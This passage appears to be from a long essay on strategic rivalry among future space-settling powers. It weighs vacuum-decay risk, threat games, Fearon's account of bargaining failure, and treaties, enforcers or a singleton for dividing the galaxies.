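Nobody knows whether a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists. On average, they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9 per cent. Hardly anyone gave an answer near the second average, though. Eleven of the 20 put the chance of triggering decay at zero, and five put it at 90 per cent or more. According to *Vacuum Decay*, a forum write-up of the survey, the average rises to 36.3 per cent among respondents who had published on the subject and were confident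 in their answers. Only 20 of the 105 physicists invited took part, so none of these averages is firm.

Some who answered zero argued that if the decay were possible, the hot early universe or some natural collision would already have set it off. *Destroying the universe* replies that natural collisions almost always involve two particles, so they show little about a collision engineered to bring very many together. Those who answered 90 per cent or more thought that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything physics allows. But practical limits also matter. Physics allows a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, for example, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

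*Destroying the universe* gives a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could destroy the universe, combining about 10 per cent through the Higgs field and 16 per cent through unknown effects of quantum gravity. The Higgs route would take less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift a person one metre. But the energy has to take the form of a huge number of Higgs particles converging in step on a tiny region, and no one knows how to arrange this. Some physicists think that very small black holes could also start the decay of the Higgs field, but making one by existing methods might take an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

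Greenblatt put the chance that something like vacuum decay is feasible at about 40 per cent, based on what he had heard from the best-informed people. Estimates from 9 to 40 per cent leave the question open, but they are too high to ignore when most of the endowment could be lost.

Defence dominance doesn't protect against vacuum decay, because it only makes resources hard to take, and triggering vacuum decay doesn't require taking any. An attacker could do it from home, without finding a moving habitat or getting past its sentries, and the defenders would have nothing to deflect. Greenblatt therefore treats vacuum decay as a separate problem from space combat. He also mentions lesser chain reactions, such as making stars explode or collapse into black holes, that could ruin a large share of the universe if anyone had a reason to start them.

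The forum write-up says the decay could be started by accident, in research that some people consider safe, or deliberately, to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone might also build the means to start it for defence, or as a threat to gain supremacy, which the write-up compares to Project Sundial, a gigantic bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. One commenter suggests that an owner who wants to use its resources quickly could start the decay in the middle of its own territory. The outer parts would survive long enough for that owner but not for patient neighbours, who would then have less reason to fight over them.

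### More settlers, more chances of disaster

Settling space would keep a disaster on one planet from ending every civilisation, but it can increase the risk from disasters that spread at the speed of light. Jordan Stone (2025), who also led the survey, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that many independent civilisations would almost inevitably produce a disaster able to end them all. Besides vacuum decay, he considers self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

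Ord has made a similar point about risks that nobody can defend against. A hundred billion settled systems would face a hundred billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. Suppose each system has a one in a trillion chance of ever triggering a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If the chance per system is one in ten billion, disaster is almost certain.

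One reply is that independence is a strong assumption and may not hold. If every colony has the same goals, or if advanced civilisations tend to agree that nobody should risk destroying everything, the number of colonies matters much less. Another reply is that an advanced civilisation could probably detect hostile replicators and destroy them before they became dangerous. That would remove replicators from Stone's list, but vacuum decay would remain.

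Distance offers some protection even against that. A reader of Stone's post points out that settlers moving away at close to the speed of light, and groups of galaxies that have lost contact with each other, can stay out of a disaster's reach. *Destroying the universe* models how much would survive. Imagine settlers spreading from one galaxy at the speed of light, with some of the galaxies they settle starting a decay as soon as they arrive. Let N be the expected number of these events within the event horizon, and r a galaxy's distance from the starting point as a share of the distance to the horizon. The galaxy's chance of survival is then

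exp(−N × (1 − r²) / 8)

Galaxies near the edge do best, because a bubble that starts behind them moves no faster than the settlers did. Averaging over the whole sphere gives the share that survives.

| Expected number of disasters | Share of galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

On average, a single vacuum decay would destroy surprisingly little, because it would usually start far away and late, after the expansion of the universe has put most galaxies beyond its reach. One that began in the Milky Way today would destroy far more.

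The model's assumption that settlers travel at the speed of light works in their favor. In practice they would be slower, and bubbles could then catch the frontier unless newly settled galaxies took a long time to produce a disaster. For settlers moving at 0.99c, the delay would have to be at least about 170 million years. If it were shorter and there were many disasters, almost nothing would survive.

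### A threat that nobody carries out

Owners can also lose a lot because a disaster is possible, even if it never happens. Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. Both want to win, but A would also be fairly content if B did.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. Surrendering lets B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

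If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A, who can predict B's choice, surrenders.

Neither player presses a button, so nothing is destroyed, but B gets the whole prize because A minds destruction more. Without the buttons, each player would have taken an even chance at the prize, worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. With them, A gets 2 and B gets 3. A's own button doesn't help it, because if B passed and A had the last decision, A would pass too, since 2.5 is better than the 1.8 it could expect from pressing.

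This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because A has the same button as B but can't copy B's strategy. Greenblatt thinks contests between owners who care mostly about long-run resources are close to a fixed-sum division, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. He also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thinks locust-like values are not that likely. Dai answers that negotiation is easy in the button game too, and the more cautious side still loses.

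However, the peaceful result depends on how much A minds losing to B and on who moves first. If A valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2, it would press the button itself, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that both lost everything. If B moved first, it would press the button at once, because A would have had no chance to surrender and B would expect only 1.5 from passing. This could easily happen between galaxies, because an offer to surrender would take 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, and B might act before then.

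Vacuum decay also differs from Dai's button, which gives whoever presses it a good chance of winning. A bubble released at home is certain to kill the owner who releases it. An owner who wants to go on living would be bluffing, and a neighbour who knew this could ignore the threat. The threat is more believable from an owner who would rather have nothing exist than let the neighbour carry on, or who has irrevocably handed the decision to a machine.

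A successful threat changes who owns the resources, and therefore what they're used for. The only waste it adds to d is what goes into maintaining the weapon and what others use to monitor it. Someone who shares A's values may still lose as much as they would in a war, because B uses everything it wins for its own ends. Carrying out a threat destroys the resources for everyone, including whoever made the threat.

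Owners who keep threatening each other can't count on every confrontation ending in surrender. Suppose 99 per cent do, and in the rest someone takes an action that has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the region. Each confrontation then has only a 0.4 per cent chance of destroying the region, but the region's chance of surviving a hundred of them is about 67 per cent.

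## Can agreements end the waste, and would they last?

Rivals who foresee a wasteful race would both do better by agreeing in advance how to divide the prize. Suppose powers A and B are about to race for 100 galaxies. A expects to win 60 and B 40, but each would use up resources worth 10 galaxies, so A would finish with 50 and B with 30. Any division that gives A more than 50 galaxies and fewer than 70 leaves both better off. If they split the 20 saved galaxies equally, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

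Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that the same reasoning applies to nearly every war. Let p be the share of the prize that A expects to win by fighting, and cA and cB the costs of fighting to each side, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

The range of deals both rivals would accept is as wide as the total they would waste by competing, so greater potential waste leaves more room for a deal.

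This result assumes that neither side likes gambling or enjoys fighting for its own sake. Locusts might not meet the second condition. If the race itself were worth an extra 10 galaxies to A, even after counting the resources it burned, A would accept no fewer than 70. That is also the most B would concede, so neither could gain from a deal. A would also gain almost nothing by sharing if it could reach every galaxy first using almost no resources, which would leave little to negotiate.

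### Why rivals might fail to agree

Even if a better deal nearly always exists, rational powers may miss it. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B are racing for 100 galaxies, and each would burn 10 of them in the race. If A expects to win 75 and B thinks A would win only 50, A demands at least 65 and B offers at most 60. They can reach a deal only if their estimates differ by less than the 20 galaxies they would burn between them. If each side would burn only a millionth of the prize, a disagreement of more than two millionths would prevent a deal. Rivals are therefore most likely to fail to agree when a race uses few resources, and then the failure wastes little.

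Rivals can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each has private information about its own strength and reason to hide or exaggerate it. Fearon recounts that before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's plan relied on superior intelligence, and explaining it to the Russians might have ruined it. A racer with an unusually fast probe would have a similar problem. Its rival wouldn't believe an unproven claim about the probe's speed, since a slower racer would say the same thing, and a demonstration might show the rival how to build a probe as fast.

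Hidden retaliatory forces cause the same problem in the settled phase. Assadi points out that if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, it might make them easier to destroy. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help, since these cryptographic methods show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But technology might also help deception more than openness.

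Rivals who agree about everything may still be unable to trust each other. Suppose that whichever of two star systems strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole prize. A peaceful division has to give each system at least as much as it could expect from a surprise attack. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, each needs at least 60 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. If each would lose 30 per cent, each needs only 40 per cent, and any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is enough. Between galaxies, where an attacker might have only a 5 per cent chance of winning, it can expect to lose more than it gains from a surprise attack, so every division is stable, however unequal.

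Trust is also difficult if one side is growing faster. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A will soon have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, B can expect 40 per cent from a war now. If it waits, it can expect nothing from a war, so A can offer it next to nothing. A might promise B half, but B has no way to hold A to the promise. Fearon stresses that B may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms of the later peace.

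This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to divide space before launch, since a small lead in building a Dyson swarm could grow quickly. Rivals may be most tempted to attack in the same period when they can most easily negotiate. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to this question and concludes that hidden information and especially the difficulty of making commitments create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

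One remedy is for the rising power to give up some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. In space, a rising power A could let its rival B launch first, or give B enough launchers to claim its galaxies before A becomes dominant. Once B has fortified those galaxies, it can rely on distance for protection instead of A's promise.

The choice of territory matters too. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A star system beside a rival's main industry could cause the same fear, but a galaxy a billion light years away could not.

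When a prize seems impossible to divide, rivals can still compensate each other with money or other territory, draw lots or take turns. Fearon therefore finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war. Assadi notes that in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They policed the system themselves.

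Two powers could likewise draw lots for a prize such as the Virgo cluster, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. There are billions of galaxies to share out, so a shortage of divisible prizes is unlikely to prevent a deal.

### Before launch and after

Before launch, the parties are close together and can put inspectors at each other's launch sites. An offer and a reply take less than an hour between Earth and Mars, about eight and a half years between the Sun and the nearest star, and 200,000 years across the Milky Way. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda they take 5 million years, so ten rounds of bargaining would take 50 million. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that a rush by groups to settle space independently could make it far harder to reach an agreement that covers everyone,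 such as a ban on a powerful weapon.

It also suggests that countries may find distant questions easier to settle than urgent ones. Any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive until a given date, so it should care less about its own share of the far future. A country might therefore give up distant claims to show that it is cooperative. 80,000 Hours admits that countries may not behave this way in practice. The effect would also weaken if launch were only a few years away, or if leaders expected to live long enough to benefit.

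Space agreements have a mixed record so far. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids countries to claim celestial bodies, so states would need a new agreement to divide the stars between them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set more demanding rules for natural resources, but the biggest space powers did not join. Since 2015 the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws on space resources. Arms control may be easier if it is agreed before anyone has built or tested the weapon.

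Even after everyone signs a treaty dividing up the galaxies, if A delays settling its share, B can secretly send probes there, and nothing A launches later may be able to overtake them. The safest solution is for each owner to send small probes to all its galaxies immediately and postpone everything else. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, this would take only hours of one star's energy output. The treaty would then remove the need for larger fleets, warships and extra probes sent on a slim chance of success, but not for the first launch.

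This also weakens Hanson's objection that enforcing property rights would slow the colonisation wave and let cheats get ahead. Owners who claim their shares at full speed leave nothing for a cheat to reach first. But this requires probes that can fly directly to their targets. If expansion proceeds in short hops, every colony along the way must choose to respect a border that its distant ancestors agreed on.

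Slow messages do less harm in the settled phase. Fifty million years of talks would take only about 0.03 per cent of the 150 billion years before groups of galaxies lose contact. Patient owners could also punish a cheat millions of years after the offence. But as Fearon points out, the prospect of future dealings doesn't protect a party that the first betrayal could eliminate. That danger may be much greater between neighbouring stars than between neighbouring galaxies.

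A treaty that only recognises borders would leave the arms in place. To reduce the resources devoted to standing defence, owners would have to disarm together, and the fewer weapons they kept, the more a cheat could gain. In the earlier model with r = 1, two owners with equal arsenals divide the contested income equally. If both agree to keep a hundredth of their weapons but one secretly keeps its whole arsenal, the cheat takes 99 per cent of that income.

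Owners can limit this danger by keeping more weapons than a rival could hide. Let m be the arsenal that the treaty allows and h the largest arsenal an owner could conceal on top of it. A cheat's share of the contested income is

(m + h) / (2m + h)

To hold a cheat to 55 per cent, the arsenal that everyone needs (m) has to be 4.5 times what an owner can hide (h), so halving h also halves m. Inspectors stationed in the other galaxy would help, because their reports would arrive no later than an attack.

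### Could a treaty outlast its makers?

Past governments might have liked to make some of their arrangements permanent, but couldn't. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* gives ageing and death as one reason. Rulers can try to pass power to children or allies, but much changes at each handover, and a long period includes many handovers. 80,000 Hours offers the US Constitution as a more hopeful example, since it survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold. That took under two and a half centuries, far less time than a single exchange of messages across the galaxy would take.

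Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make institutions far more stable, because AI systems needn't age or change their goals. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

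This shows how a treaty might survive, but not why rivals would sign one. The institution is secure because the leading powers have already united behind it, which is the hard part if they distrust one another. It could also face civilisations that never signed.

Rivals could try to overcome their distrust by building the enforcer together. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", an idea from Bostrom and Shulman for robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders from their makers. But each side might build in a hidden advantage. A 2015 programming contest invited entrants to write harmless-looking software that would secretly cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program altered how much data the inspection software compared, so that a country could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a weapon and get credit for dismantling weapons it still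 had.

Some people expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts that this will be enough, because it may be hard to predict what a system will do from its code if future systems resemble today's neural networks.

He also suggests that the parties place large sums in escrow, where a third party holds the money and keeps it if they cheat. Galactic owners could offer star systems as security, but a neutral party strong enough to keep them from their former owner might itself be a threat.

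An agreement that divides territory may be easier to maintain than one that relies on promises. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that early events could shape the future for an extremely long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* briefly applies this argument to space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. On this view, a division agreed before launch could last without any court or police force.

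There are good reasons to doubt that the arrangement would last everywhere. Millidge gives defenders only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, so the argument that it would last is much stronger for whole galaxies than for the single star systems in Forethought's example. An owner's heirs may also quarrel among themselves, or want something different from what the owner wanted. Even stable borders may depend on owners staying armed.

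If one power broke an agreement and seized most of the galaxies, the same defences that would make a fair division stable would also protect what it had taken. An unfair border can be just as peaceful as a fair one, so people who value fairness have more at stake in the first allocation than people who only want to avoid waste.

### One ruler or one rule?

Bostrom's singleton would put one authority over all rivals, so they wouldn't need to trust each other. That authority could be a democracy or a dictatorship. According to the online explainer *What is lock in*, the physicist Riedel uses the idea of a singleton to define lock-in, so that an AI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change.

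No single office could govern several galaxies, because its orders would take millions of years to arrive. A cosmic singleton would need loyal enforcers in every region, all following the same rules, so in practice it would look a lot like a treaty with treaty bots everywhere. Assadi notes that the line between a government and close cooperation is blurred even on Earth. He isn't sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation.

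The difference is mainly how much the enforcers may control. A narrow treaty could require owners to respect each other's claims, limit certain weapons and admit inspectors. Owners wouldn't have to agree on how to live, because each could otherwise do as it liked inside its own borders. This could prevent a race for claimed galaxies and most of the arming between owners. A locust that stayed within its borders could still use its galaxy for ends that others found worthless, but it wouldn't waste anyone else's.

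Vacuum decay is much harder to handle this way, because an owner could start it deep inside its own territory. A ban would need inspectors in every laboratory of every owner close enough for a decay bubble to reach the others. The case for a single ruler is much stronger if vacuum decay is possible, because the rule that prevents it may have to be almost as intrusive as a world government.

A ruler brings its own risks. Carlsmith worries about tyranny and incompetence, and 80,000 Hours warns that bad governance could produce some of the worst imaginable futures, especially if totalitarian regimes turn out to be easier to maintain beyond Earth. Suppose rivalry in the settled phase would waste 10 per cent of what is left after the race, and a ruler could prevent all of that waste. If the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of squandering everything, the expected loss is the same with or without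 a ruler. If rivalry would waste only 1 per cent, a ruler is worth having only if its chance of squandering everything is below 1 per cent. Only a danger on the scale of vacuum decay could justify a much larger risk.

A narrow treaty can fail in fewer ways, as long as its enforcers can't exceed their powers. Suppose ten equally strong owners set up an enforcer twice as strong as any one of them. It can outmatch a single cheat, but the ten together are five times as strong as the enforcer and could remove it. To be able to do so, they have to keep their own weapons, so they still devote some resources to standing defences as insurance against the enforcer. They also have to coordinate across distances that slow their response.

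Where defence has the advantage over attack, the enforcer may only be able to contain a cheat. Containment protects other people's galaxies, but it might not stop a forbidden experiment.

Even an honest enforcer could be enforcing bad rules. The founders would divide galaxies and ban weapons based on what they knew before launch, and they might be wrong about dark energy, black holes or what is worth having. They could allow amendments by unanimous consent, but then any owner who benefited from a mistake could veto its correction. If a majority could change the rules, a minority would have a reason to keep its weapons, because the majority might one day vote to take its territory.
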